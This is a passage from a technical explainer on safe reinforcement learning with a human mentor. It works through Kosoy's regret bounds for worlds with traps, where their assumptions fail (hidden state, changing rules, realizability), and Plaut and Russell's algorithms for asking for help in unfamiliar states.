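The number of queries is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4). For a horizon of H steps, the total regret is therefore of order H^(3/4) and the number of queries is of order H^(1/4). Making the horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on average loss and only doubles the number of queries.

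For comparison, *dimensional regret without resets* proves normalised regret of order (1−γ)^(1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, when there are no traps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average loss to 1% takes a horizon of about 10⁴ steps, compared with 10⁸ with traps and a mentor. Kosoy gives no lower bound for the problem with traps, so part of that gap may come from the proof rather than the traps.

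### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof begins with an imaginary version of the problem. Whenever the agent is about to discard the true hypothesis, a signal identifies it as true, so the true hypothesis always survives. This already assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the agent's initial list.

As long as the agent has not ruled out the true hypothesis, it takes an action directly only if the real mentor has a positive probability of taking it. By the safety condition, that action is in A⁰. The mentor's own actions are also in A⁰, so the expected long-run value never falls, whether the agent or the mentor is acting.

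This lets Kosoy examine one interval at a time. Within an interval, the agent can lose reward and finish in a worse position than an optimal agent would. Because long-run value has not fallen in expectation, the agent loses only about as much from the worse position as from a recoverable mistake. About H/T intervals matter within a horizon of H steps, and after normalisation their combined loss is of order t̄/T. The argument relies on a finite MDP because the current state has to contain everything relevant to the future and the loss from a recoverable mistake has to be finite.

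The proof must also limit the number of queries. Suppose the agent asks because its planned action failed the test. The hypothesis it drew has a probability of at least η, and under that hypothesis the mentor takes the planned action with a probability above ε, by the competence condition. Some other surviving hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, rules the action out. Kosoy shows that the expected information from seeing whether the mentor takes the action is therefore at least of order ηε. The agent may instead ask because it has discarded the hypothesis it drew and no action passes the test. Then whatever the mentor does contradicts some surviving hypothesis. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, the entropy of an even spread over N hypotheses, and each query removes some of it. The expected number of queries is therefore at most of order ln N/(ηε).

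If ε were zero, the mentor might never demonstrate the best action, and the agent could ask forever without learning whether that action was safe. If there were infinitely many equally likely hypotheses, the agent would have unlimited uncertainty to resolve. The 2017 post extends the result to a countable list of hypotheses. The agent's regret still tends to zero under each one, but no single rate of convergence holds for all of them.

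A similar argument limits the reward the agent loses by following a wrong hypothesis. If its rewards would look the same whichever hypothesis were true, the policy it is following is optimal anyway. Otherwise, it learns from the rewards. Kosoy proves that the information gained in an interval is at least 2η times the square of the expected loss. Total information is at most ln N, so the total loss is also bounded, which produces the square root in the theorem. The argument depends on the agent seeing its rewards and on all the hypotheses sharing one reward function.

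Finally, Kosoy removes the imaginary signal, so the agent can now discard the true hypothesis. Each time the agent discards a hypothesis, the chance that it is the true one is at most η, and this can happen at most N−1 times. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability of ever discarding the true one is therefore at most η(N−1). Normalised regret cannot exceed 1, so these cases add at most a constant times ηN to the regret.

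The agent can take an unsafe action only after it has discarded the true hypothesis. In the canal example, suppose "deep" is true, but the hypotheses also differ on how often the road is clear, with half of all trips clear under "deep" and three quarters under "shallow". Each clear trip multiplies the odds of "shallow" by 1.5. If the robot starts by drawing "deep" and then has 12 clear trips in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096, the probability of "deep" falls to about 0.8%. The robot discards it, and the canal now passes the test. The robot may then drive in without asking, even though the mentor has never given it any reason to think the canal was safe.

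The same step also gives a lifetime safety guarantee, because the limit η(N−1) depends on the number of discarded hypotheses rather than the number of steps, and so covers the agent's entire run, however long. For a fixed γ, an agent with known η and N is safe for its lifetime with probability 1−δ, where δ is η(N−1) on average over the hypotheses. A regret bound alone would not guarantee this, since a catastrophe many horizons from now has almost no effect on discounted reward. Kosoy's remark that her agent is "safe not just asymptotically" is correct in this sense, provided that the list includes a true hypothesis and the mentor has zero probability of taking an unsafe action.

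### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Take 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, a mentor with ε = 0.1, and recoverable mistakes that cost 9 units of reward. Kosoy leaves the constant C unspecified, so set it to 1 for illustration. Then

Ξ = (10⁶ × 2.303 × 15 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 136.

For the bound on regret to be below 0.01, (1−γ)^(1/4) must be below 0.01/136, which means a horizon of about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ steps, or 1.1 billion years at one decision per second. Up to a horizon of about 345 million steps, or 11 years, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, because normalised regret can never exceed 1.

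At the longer horizon, Kosoy's formulas give a threshold η of about 0.0001 and intervals of about 10,000 steps. The four terms of the theorem then have these values:

| Term | Source of the loss | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ηN | Discarding the true hypothesis | 0.0010 |
| t̄/T | Ending an interval in a worse but recoverable position | 0.0009 |
| Square root | Acting on a wrong hypothesis | 0.00008 |
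| Last term | Queries to the mentor | 0.0010 |

They add up to about 0.003 on average over the ten hypotheses. To cover the worst one, Kosoy multiplies by ten, which gives 0.03 rather than 0.01. The figures differ because C stands for one constant in the theorem and a larger one in the corollary, so setting both to 1 is inconsistent by a factor of three. The required horizon grows with the fourth power of the constant, so this factor makes it 81 times longer.

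The human's workload is light by comparison. With ε = 0.1, the proof bounds the expected number of queries, averaged over the hypotheses, by 61/η while the true hypothesis remains under consideration. That is about 600,000 queries, or one every 57 billion steps of the horizon. The average probability of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most 0.0009.

The horizon is long mostly because of the number of hypotheses, N. It is proportional to N⁶ ln N, so going from 10 hypotheses to 20 makes it 83 times longer, while a mentor who is ten times less likely to pick the best action makes it only 7 times longer. An agent that is unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts has about a million hypotheses and needs a horizon of roughly 3 × 10⁴⁷ steps. The horizon is also longer because the guarantee covers the worst hypothesis. With ten hypotheses, a guarantee on the average would need only 3.5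 × 10¹² steps. *Dimensional regret without resets* replaces the number of hypotheses with measures of how complex they are as a family, but so far only for worlds without traps. Kosoy says she aims to extend this to delegation.

At a horizon of 3.5 × 10¹⁶, the proof guarantees a loss of at most 1% for every problem with these parameters. This is not a forecast of how long such an agent takes to learn, because the proof overestimates losses at several points. If the agent asks even one question during an interval, the proof counts the whole interval, here 10,000 steps, as lost. It then multiplies the loss by 1/η, another factor of 10,000, in case the agent rarely draws the true hypothesis, although an agent that has nearly finished learning draws it almost every time. The canal example shows how loose this kind of bound can be. The general formula allows about 1,800 queries there, but the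 robot asks at most 44 if the mentor's choices are the only evidence.

The calculation rules out using the bound as a safety case for a real system, since the bound does not show that an agent with a ten-year lifetime will lose little. The theorem is valuable because it shows that the problem has a solution and which assumptions are enough. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, presents it similarly. It acknowledges "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" and reports Kosoy's view that the model already captures some of the most essential features of learning with a human in the loop.

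### Does the theorem need an ergodic world?

Michael Cohen raised a more basic doubt in an unanswered comment on the 2017 post. He found that a proof assumes all states are reachable from the starting state, on the grounds that the others can be discarded. He pointed out that discarding them might leave only one state. It seemed to him that the result applied only to ergodic MDPs, which would mean it avoided the problem of traps by assuming there were none.

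The objection depends on confusing two kinds of reachability. The line in the proof removes states that can never occur, whatever anyone does, which changes nothing. It does not require the remaining states to be reachable from one another. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can reach both Heaven and Hell from the start, so both stay in the model, even though it can leave neither. The model shrinks to a single state only if the agent could never have left its starting state, in which case it has no trap to avoid. The line also appears only in a supporting argument about corrupt states, where rewards or advice are no longer reliable, and the main theorem has no such condition.

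The definition of sanity is further evidence for this. If the agent could get from any state to any other, every state would have the same long-run value, since the finite time spent getting there doesn't affect value in the limit. Every action would then be in A⁰, so the safety condition would exclude nothing and Kosoy would have had no reason to include it. Plaut and colleagues also list her paper as one of only two that use outside help to bound regret on reward in multichain MDPs.

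Cohen also questioned the post's statement that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning. He was right, because bounds for communicating MDPs don't require episodes. The abstract of the 2019 paper contains a more careful statement, that most known regret bounds either are episodic or assume a world without traps.

In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy may have added to the confusion by describing finite MDPs as a special case of "environments satisfying sufficient ergodicity assumptions". The property all finite MDPs share is much weaker than textbook ergodicity. Under any fixed policy, a finite MDP eventually settles into a group of states that it keeps revisiting, and the average reward settles too, so long-run value is well defined. The group it settles into can depend on the agent's first move, and in Heaven or Hell one of the two groups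 is Hell.

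## What the Markov decision process assumption asks of the world

Kosoy's theorem covers worlds with traps, but only if the world is a finite MDP and one of the agent's hypotheses describes it correctly. When people say that a guarantee "assumes an MDP", they usually mean several things at once:

- The agent observes everything about the current state that affects what happens next.
- The rules do not change over time.
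- The world has few enough states that the agent keeps returning to them.
- The true rules are on the agent's list of hypotheses (realizability).
- The agent's actions cannot alter its own program and memory, or the overseer's judgement.

Each of these can fail while the others hold.

### A gauge the agent cannot see

Suppose a mentor runs a plant with a valve. Whenever a batch is ready, the mentor reads a pressure gauge, opens the valve if the pressure is low and waits if it is high. Opening the valve at high pressure bursts the pipe and ends production for good. The pressure is high on a random 1% of these occasions. The agent has no access to the gauge, so its model has a single state, "batch ready", for both high and low pressure.

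The mentor is sane, since they never open the valve at high pressure and always take the best action. The agent sees only that the mentor opens the valve 99 times in 100. At first it may suspect that opening the valve is dangerous, but a sane mentor would then never open it, so the agent drops that hypothesis the first time it asks and the mentor opens the valve. Every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor a positive probability of opening the valve in the state "batch ready", so the agent now opens it without asking. Each time, the pipe has a 1% chance of bursting. The chance of a burst within 69 openings is about 50%, and the chance of 500 openings without one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

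The proof fails where it infers that an action is safe in a state because the mentor might take it there. The plant has two states, which the agent treats as one. At low pressure, both opening and waiting are in A⁰, the set of actions that lose no long-run value, but at high pressure only waiting is. The mentor stays within A⁰ in both states, but its possible actions in the merged state include opening, which is fatal at high pressure.

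Watching the mentor for longer does not help. Kosoy assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. In the merged state this is false, because opening the valve never bursts the pipe when the mentor does it and bursts it 1% of the time when the agent does. Her conditions allow a hypothesis with a 1% risk only if it also implies that the mentor never opens the valve, and the agent has already seen the mentor open it. Under all the remaining hypotheses, opening the valve is harmless, and 10,000 safe openings by the mentor would fit them perfectly. Testing might not reveal the problem either. If the pressure were high on only one occasion in 10,000, the agent would pass a trial of 500 openings about 95% of the time.

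No algorithm can do better at this plant as long as the agent observes nothing related to the pressure. Suppose the only reward is one point for each successful opening. Over 10,000 occasions, the mentor would earn 9,900 points on average. An agent that makes 100 queries gets at most 100 points from the mentor's openings, plus an average of at most 99 from its own before the pipe bursts. To come close to the mentor's total, it has to ask almost every time, so it can't achieve low regret with few queries. The practical remedy is to connect the gauge to the agent.

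Some hidden facts are harmless because they never change. Baumann and colleagues imagine deploying the delivery robot in either a small town or a big city, which carry different risks of destruction. The robot may not know which place it is in, but that never changes, so each place can be a separate hypothesis. If the direct route is completely safe in the town, the robot soon learns where it is from the mentor's choice of route. The gauge, by contrast, is dangerous because its reading keeps changing after the agent has stopped asking the mentor.

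The standard model of a world with hidden state is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy said that an extension to POMDPs and infinite state spaces should be possible, but that the precise assumptions were an open problem. She also suggested judging the mentor's safety by what the mentor believes about the world instead of by what is true. The agent would then do as well as possible according to the mentor's beliefs, and building it would be the mentor's best strategy given what they know. This would help with facts hidden from both the agent and the mentor, but the agent would still need to ask about a gauge that only the mentor can read.

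### Rules that change after the agent has learned them

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that in a changing environment, having once seen the mentor take an action in some state does not show that the action is still safe there. For example, a robot might learn from its mentor in January that it can drive across a frozen lake, and still treat the crossing as safe in March, when the ice is thin. Kosoy's agent is particularly prone to this error because it sets the probability of a discarded hypothesis to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If in January it discarded the hypothesis that the ice will not hold, it will not ask the mentor before crossing in March.

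Designers who foresee the change can add the date or the thickness of the ice to the state. In principle this always works, because any world satisfies the Markov property if the state includes everything that has happened so far. The rules are then fixed, but no such state ever occurs twice, so the agent can't learn from repetition.

Other learning agents have the same effect as a changing world. Suppose two robots share a one-lane bridge. While the mentor drives the first robot, the second always gives way, so the mentor crosses without stopping and the first robot learns to do the same. Then the second robot learns that not giving way saves time, and the two collide, even though the mentor made no mistake and the bridge has not changed. Baumann and colleagues explain that such an environment appears unstable to each agent because it does not know how the others are learning. They also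 cite the "big world hypothesis" that a world too complex for the agent to model can appear to change even if its rules are fixed.

The mentor can change too. Each of Kosoy's hypotheses gives the mentor fixed probabilities of taking each action in each state, so they don't account for a person who gets tired or comes to trust the agent. The agent may even cause the change. For example, if it writes the summaries the mentor relies on and settles on a format that omits warning signs, the mentor's answers will get worse, but the agent will still treat them as evidence of what is safe. In reality, the agent's actions can also alter its own program and memory, which the model places outside the world, beyond the reach of any action.

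Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a "corrupt" state, where the advice or the agent's inputs have become unreliable. For gradual changes, such as a slow drift in values, she suggested in the same discussion keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to the mentor's. If no course of events is more than ten times as likely with the agent in charge as with the mentor, then the agent's probability of catastrophe is at most ten times the mentor's. This limits the risk, but it also restricts how far the agent can improve on the mentor. The factor of ten applies to whole histories, so an agent that is 1% more likely than the mentor to take each step of some course of action exceeds that limit after 232 steps.

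### When the truth is not on the list

Kosoy's proof relies on realizability because the true hypothesis stops the agent from doing anything the mentor never would. Suppose a robot has two hypotheses that differ on which of two roads is flooded, but under both of them the mentor also uses a tunnel. In fact the tunnel destroys robots and the mentor never goes near it. Both hypotheses allow the tunnel, so the robot drives in without asking, although the mentor could have warned it.

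The hypotheses that an agent in the physical world considers normally don't include the true one. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any exact Markov description of the real world would have an astronomically large number of states. A family of hypotheses that included the exact laws of physics would also be too large to use, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent inside it.

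Other agents also cause difficulty, even in a small world. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players of a known game, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. If both players use such strategies, at least one of them faces an opponent outside the class they assumed. This is known as the grain of truth problem, and finding a general and natural class that contains its own learners remains an open question.

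Some regret bounds tolerate a wrong model by adding a loss proportional to its error. Appel and Kosoy object that these bounds typically need the model to be roughly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. In particular, an agent that avoids danger has no data about the dangerous states. Small errors also add up. In the plant, the hypothesis that opening the valve is harmless is wrong by only one percentage point, but the agent is almost certain to burst the pipe within 500 openings. If an agent underestimates the risk of ruin at each step, the error has to be well below 1/H to be negligible over a horizon of H steps. No realistic model is accurate enough for the horizon of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ steps calculated earlier.

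An alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and only compares the agent with the best policy in a given class. Such guarantees exist for simpler problems, but Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning they usually require an unmanageable amount of data. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning (Extended Abstract)* likewise treats it as known that agnostic policy learning from a reasonable amount of data is impossible in the standard online setting without further assumptions.

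### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Kosoy has also worked on a third option, in which a hypothesis may be incomplete. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies it to bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms and the world has no states. An ordinary hypothesis gives each arm one probability distribution over outcomes, while an imprecise hypothesis gives each arm a set of distributions, from which an adversary may pick any member in each round.

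For example, a hypothesis might be that one arm gives a point between 60% and 80% of the time, and another exactly half the time. It counts as true as long as the real frequencies stay within those limits, even if they vary from round to round. The agent's benchmark is the best reward the true hypothesis guarantees, here 0.6 points per round. So the agent has to do as well as someone who knew the limits but could not predict what would happen within them.

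Appel and Kosoy extend this to a much wider range of decisions. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict objects fairly well with ordinary probabilities but can describe people only by a range of possible behaviour, which may depend on how the robot has treated them before. Realizability becomes a weaker assumption, because the list needs only one hypothesis whose limits hold in the world. The approach also allows for changing rules and other learners, since the adversary can react to everything that has happened. For episodic MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their algorithm has regret of order H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, but it is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a class of bandit problems that has an efficient algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that several slightly more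 general classes are NP-hard.

None of these results covers traps. Bandits have no states in which an agent could get trapped, and in Appel and Kosoy's MDP result, the agent starts over in every episode.

Treating an agent's whole life as one long series of rounds in their framework would not help. A hypothesis in that framework guarantees a minimum expected reward for each action in every round, regardless of what happened before. A wrecked delivery robot earns nothing whatever it does, so a true hypothesis about a robot that can be wrecked can guarantee no more than zero for any action. Because regret is measured against that guarantee, a robot that drives into the crowd has no regret.

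A richer version with permanent states would face the Heaven or Hell problem again. An ordinary hypothesis is an imprecise one whose sets each contain a single distribution, so the two worlds in that example would still be possible and no learner could do well in both. Kosoy's wider research programme on imprecise hypotheses is called infra-Bayesianism. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents it as a way to model agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do where there might be traps. The 2019 theorem deals with traps by using a mentor, which the later results lack, but it requires a complete and true hypothesis, while they allow an incomplete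 one.

### States that never recur and the baseline path

Cohen and Hutter describe a simple method for a weak agent in a simple world, in which the agent watches the mentor and, in each state, takes only actions that the mentor has already taken there. The method is useless if states do not recur, and Cohen and Hutter observe that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. With 40 yes-or-no sensor readings, a world can have over a trillion states. At one state per second, visiting each once would take about 35,000 years.

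In some simple worlds, no state ever recurs. Baumann and colleagues discuss a game in which a player stakes everything on each coin toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The next payoff depends on the player's current wealth, so the state must include wealth. Every toss multiplies wealth by 3/2 or 3/5, which adds a factor of 3 to the numerator, so the same amount never comes up twice.

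Kosoy's theorem does not need states to recur, because its bound depends on the number of hypotheses. It does need a finite number of states, and it relies on realizability instead of recurrence, so a short list of hypotheses has to include a correct description of a huge world. Another option is to assume local generalisation, meaning that what the mentor does in one state is almost as safe in similar states.

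In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy proposed assuming that the mentor's path (the baseline) never strays too far from the optimal path except in a catastrophe. This assumption might replace finiteness. If getting back never takes more than D steps, an agent that takes over from the mentor can rejoin the optimal path after losing at most D steps' reward. D could then serve the same purpose as the loss from a recoverable mistake in the finite theorem, however many states the world has. A less ambitious version replaces the optimal path with some chosen target path.

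She defended the condition by arguing that most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences. This is a sensible answer for routine work. A van driver who takes a wrong turn cannot recover the fuel, but can make the next delivery just as well. The condition is also far weaker than requiring every state to be reachable from every other. It concerns only the states a competent person actually visits, so a cliff beside the road does not violate it if the mentor never drives off.

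The word "most" is a problem because even rare exceptions add up. Suppose one reasonable-looking action in a million permanently reduces the attainable reward by 1%. An agent that acts once per second takes such an action about every 12 days. After 100 million actions, a little over three years, only about 37% of the original reward is still attainable. If exceptions occur at any fixed rate, the average loss does not shrink to zero as the horizon grows, so the guarantee is no longer asymptotic in the original sense. It could still be useful for an agent with a short, limited job. But "superficially reasonable" describes what people ordinarily do, and an agent that has learned to outperform its mentor will sometimes do other things, whose effects we can predict much less well from human experience.

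The condition also does not address missing information. In the plant with the hidden gauge, the mentor always acts optimally, so the baseline and optimal paths are the same and D is zero, but the agent still bursts the pipe.

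## Asking for help in states never seen before

Kosoy's theorem can handle a huge world only if a short list of hypotheses includes a correct description of it. Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and their co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, use no such list. Their agent can measure how similar two states are, and it asks for help when the current state is too different from those it has already asked about. The researchers still model the world as an MDP, but they allow infinitely many states, and no state needs to occur twice.

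### A problem in which only survival counts

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) starts with a simpler problem that has no ordinary rewards. At each of T steps, the agent observes an input, which can be any description of its situation. It then either acts or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, and the model does not define it in terms of traps.

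Multiplying the payoffs of all the steps gives the probability of never causing a catastrophe. The agent never sees its payoffs, which is realistic because a driver can observe whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns about danger only from the mentor's answers. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which may be worse than optimal. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's survival probability minus the logarithm of the agent's, both calculated on the inputs the agent meets. A regret of 0.01 means that the agent is about 1% less likely to survive than the mentor would be.

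Most learning theory requires only that average regret vanish. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to vanish as the horizon grows, which they call "subconstant" regret. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to fall to zero.

### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, then in the worst case its probability of survival also falls to zero. This holds for any algorithm, even if the mentor never takes a risk.

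In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The other action's risk rises linearly from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) at its midpoint, where L limits how fast risk can change with the input. An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so in a section where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and on average it is wrong half the time.

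If there are too few sections, the agent can learn everything by asking once in each. If there are as many sections as steps, wrong actions do so little harm that total regret stays around L/8 however long the run. Plaut and colleagues choose a number between these extremes, the square root of the product of T and the number of queries.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 100 queries in a million steps. There are 10,000 sections, and the agent never asks in at least 9,900 of them. It takes about 495,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. With 10,000 queries, there are 100,000 sections and the chance of survival is about 32%. An agent that keeps asking on 1% of steps has roughly the same chance over longer runs of this construction, but if it asks on a shrinking share of steps, its chance of survival approaches zero as the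 runs get longer.

This world is hard because the mentor's policy gets more complicated as the horizon grows, switching between the two actions at thousands of arbitrary points. Few real mentors behave like that, so Plaut and colleagues then limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

### When the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn

The positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d. For two actions, it is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. For example, the class of all policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some threshold" has VC dimension 1, because no threshold makes a car brake for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. In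 the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and has no upper limit.

A finite VC dimension is not enough if an adversary picks the inputs. Against a learner that is trying to find the braking threshold, the adversary can always present the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still be, and the learner has to guess every time. The theorem therefore adds one of two conditions:

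- The inputs are "σ-smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. An adversary then cannot keep homing in on a single point.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For thresholds this number is infinite.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and query rate both tend to zero. They conclude that an agent that could learn the mentor's policy in a world without catastrophes can also learn it in a world with them, provided it can ask for help and answers carry over between similar inputs.

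Most of their bounds contain unspecified constants, but one result for inputs on a line does not. That result requires neither smoothness nor a finite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm divides the line into buckets of width 1/g. It asks the mentor the first time an input falls in a bucket and repeats the answer for later inputs there. After a bucket has been used T/g times, the algorithm splits it in two and asks again. It can make mistakes only in a bucket where the mentor's policy changes, and repeated splitting makes that bucket smaller.

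If the mentor's policy divides the inputs into K intervals and takes one action on each, the agent's probability of survival is at most 2LKT/g² below the mentor's. If the inputs also lie between 0 and 1, the agent makes at most 5g queries. A policy that switches actions at a single threshold has K = 2. With L = 1, a million steps and g = 20,000, the agent asks on at most 10% of steps, and its probability of survival is at most one percentage point below the mentor's. Over 100 million steps, g = 200,000 gives the same survival guarantee with queries on at most 1% of steps. This is an explicit safety bound for a finite run, but it applies only when one number can describe the situation.

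### What local generalisation means

*Avoiding Catastrophe* ends with the open problem of whether an agent can also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible moves and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues answered yes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026).

They describe each state by n numbers, so that states are points in n-dimensional space. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and P(s, a) the probability distribution of the next state after action a. Local generalisation holds with constant L if, for any two states s and s′,

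‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

The left side compares the effects of taking two actions in state s, the one the mentor would take in s and the one the mentor would take in s′. It is the most that this choice can change the probability of any event at the next step. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action from s′ changes the probability of any such event, including a crash, by at most two percentage points.

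The assumption restricts where the mentor can switch from one action to another. If one action leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, the left side is 1, so the mentor can't prefer the opposite action in any state closer than 1/L. A strip where both actions are nearly equivalent must separate a region where only one is safe from a region where only the other is. A driver avoiding a tree fits this description, because either side is fine at the point where the driver would switch from passing on the left to passing on the right.

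Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3.1 mm spot probably carries much the same risk as a 3 mm spot of the same density and location. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when size is measured in millimetres. They reply that the two spots are then not really similar, and a better description of the state would place them far apart. This is reasonable, but someone still has to find that description or a measure of distance that agrees with it.

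Without some assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the inputs are smooth and the mentor's policy comes from a class of finite VC dimension. In the survival problem, the assumption holds automatically if the mentor is optimal and the risk of each action changes gradually with the input.

### The algorithm

The agent combines an ordinary learner, which takes no account of catastrophes, with a test of familiarity. At each step it works as follows:

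1. The default learner proposes an action, which is its prediction of what the mentor would do.
2. The agent looks at its stored examples in which the mentor took that same action, and finds the one closest to the current state.
3. If that example is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
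5. With probability k/T, it also uses the step to train the default learner on the mentor's answer, even if the state is familiar.

A state can be familiar for one action and not for another. If the mentor has braked but never accelerated in similar states, the agent can brake without asking but has to ask before accelerating.

The default learner can be any algorithm that makes few enough mistakes. The version that Plaut and colleagues write out keeps a weight on each of many candidate policies and predicts by a weighted vote. After each training query, it cuts the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor to about 37% of its previous value, then rescales all the weights.

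### From few mistakes to high reward

The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It begins with a learner that receives the mentor's action after every prediction. Because the mentor's policy is in the known class, this learner makes only about d·log T + 1/σ mistakes in total.

The first reduction removes most of the feedback. If the learner hears the answer on only k randomly chosen steps out of T, its number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most about T/k. For a one-dimensional world and a million steps, Plaut and colleagues' formula sets k at about 31,600, so this upper bound is about 32.

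Even 32 mistakes would be unacceptable if one of them could be fatal. The second reduction adds the familiarity test, which limits the risk from each mistake. Whenever the agent acts without help, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most ε away. Local generalisation then implies that the action adds at most Lε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes. In the example, ε is 0.001, so this bound is about 3% if L = 1 and we ignore the factor d·log T + 1/σ.

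The test leads to extra queries, and the proof has to bound their number. The limit on mistakes covers the queries made when the default learner's proposal was wrong. When the proposal was right, any two queries with the same answer must be more than ε apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit in a bounded region. With ε = 0.001, about 1,000 points fit in an interval of length 1, but the number grows to about 10³⁰ in ten dimensions. The agent then has to use a much looser standard of familiarity.

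The third reduction goes from survival to reward without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split regret against the mentor into two parts:

- *State-based regret* is what the mentor earns on their own path, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits.
- *Action-based regret* is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent's own actions earn there.

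If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, all the regret is state-based. Some standards treat an agent in Hell as a success because they measure only action-based regret.

Action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, since a mistake loses at most 1 in immediate reward. To limit state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues reuse the bound on added risk from the survival problem. The payoffs in that problem can be any probabilities that satisfy local generalisation, and the same bound holds for every choice of them because the agent never sees them. They set the payoff to the probability that the next state falls in some chosen set. The bound then implies that, at any step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most the total added risk. If that risk is R, the agent loses at most R per step, or RT over a run of T steps,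 by being in worse states than the mentor.

This intermediate result is also a safety guarantee. If the set is Hell, or any other group of states that nobody can leave, the agent's probability of being there by step T exceeds the mentor's by at most R. Since R tends to zero as the horizon grows, the theorem shows that the agent's total added risk relative to the mentor vanishes, as does its average regret.

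### The price of extra dimensions

Total regret against the mentor is at most of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. (If the Littlestone dimension is finite, d stands for that dimension and the 1/σ terms disappear.) Leaving out everything except the power of T, the share of steps with a query is T^(−1/(2n+2)):

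| Dimensions | Queries in 1 million steps | Queries in 1 billion steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |

With these settings, the agent asks at least as often as these percentages indicate, because they equal k/T, the rate at which the algorithm asks at random to train its default learner. Queries in unfamiliar states add to this rate. A backup driver for a car with a ten-dimensional state would have to answer on more than half of the first million steps, and a real car's sensors produce far more than ten numbers.

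The bound on average regret has the same power of T, but the factor d·log T also matters there. At a million steps this factor is about 14 even for d = 1, so the bound is about 44% of the maximum reward rather than 3%. *Avoiding Catastrophe* balances queries and safety differently. For a million steps in one dimension, its algorithm asks for help about 10% of the time, and its added risk is of order 1% instead of 3%, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

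Traps do not seem to cause the poor scaling. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite worlds in which every mistake is recoverable. The poor scaling comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, and this agent starts with none. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it recorded examples at the start, which could considerably reduce the number of queries.

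### One agent for an unlimited run

The algorithm has to know T in advance, because both ε and k depend on it. Plaut and colleagues note that a standard "doubling trick" removes this requirement. The agent runs with a short horizon, then restarts with one twice as long, and so on.

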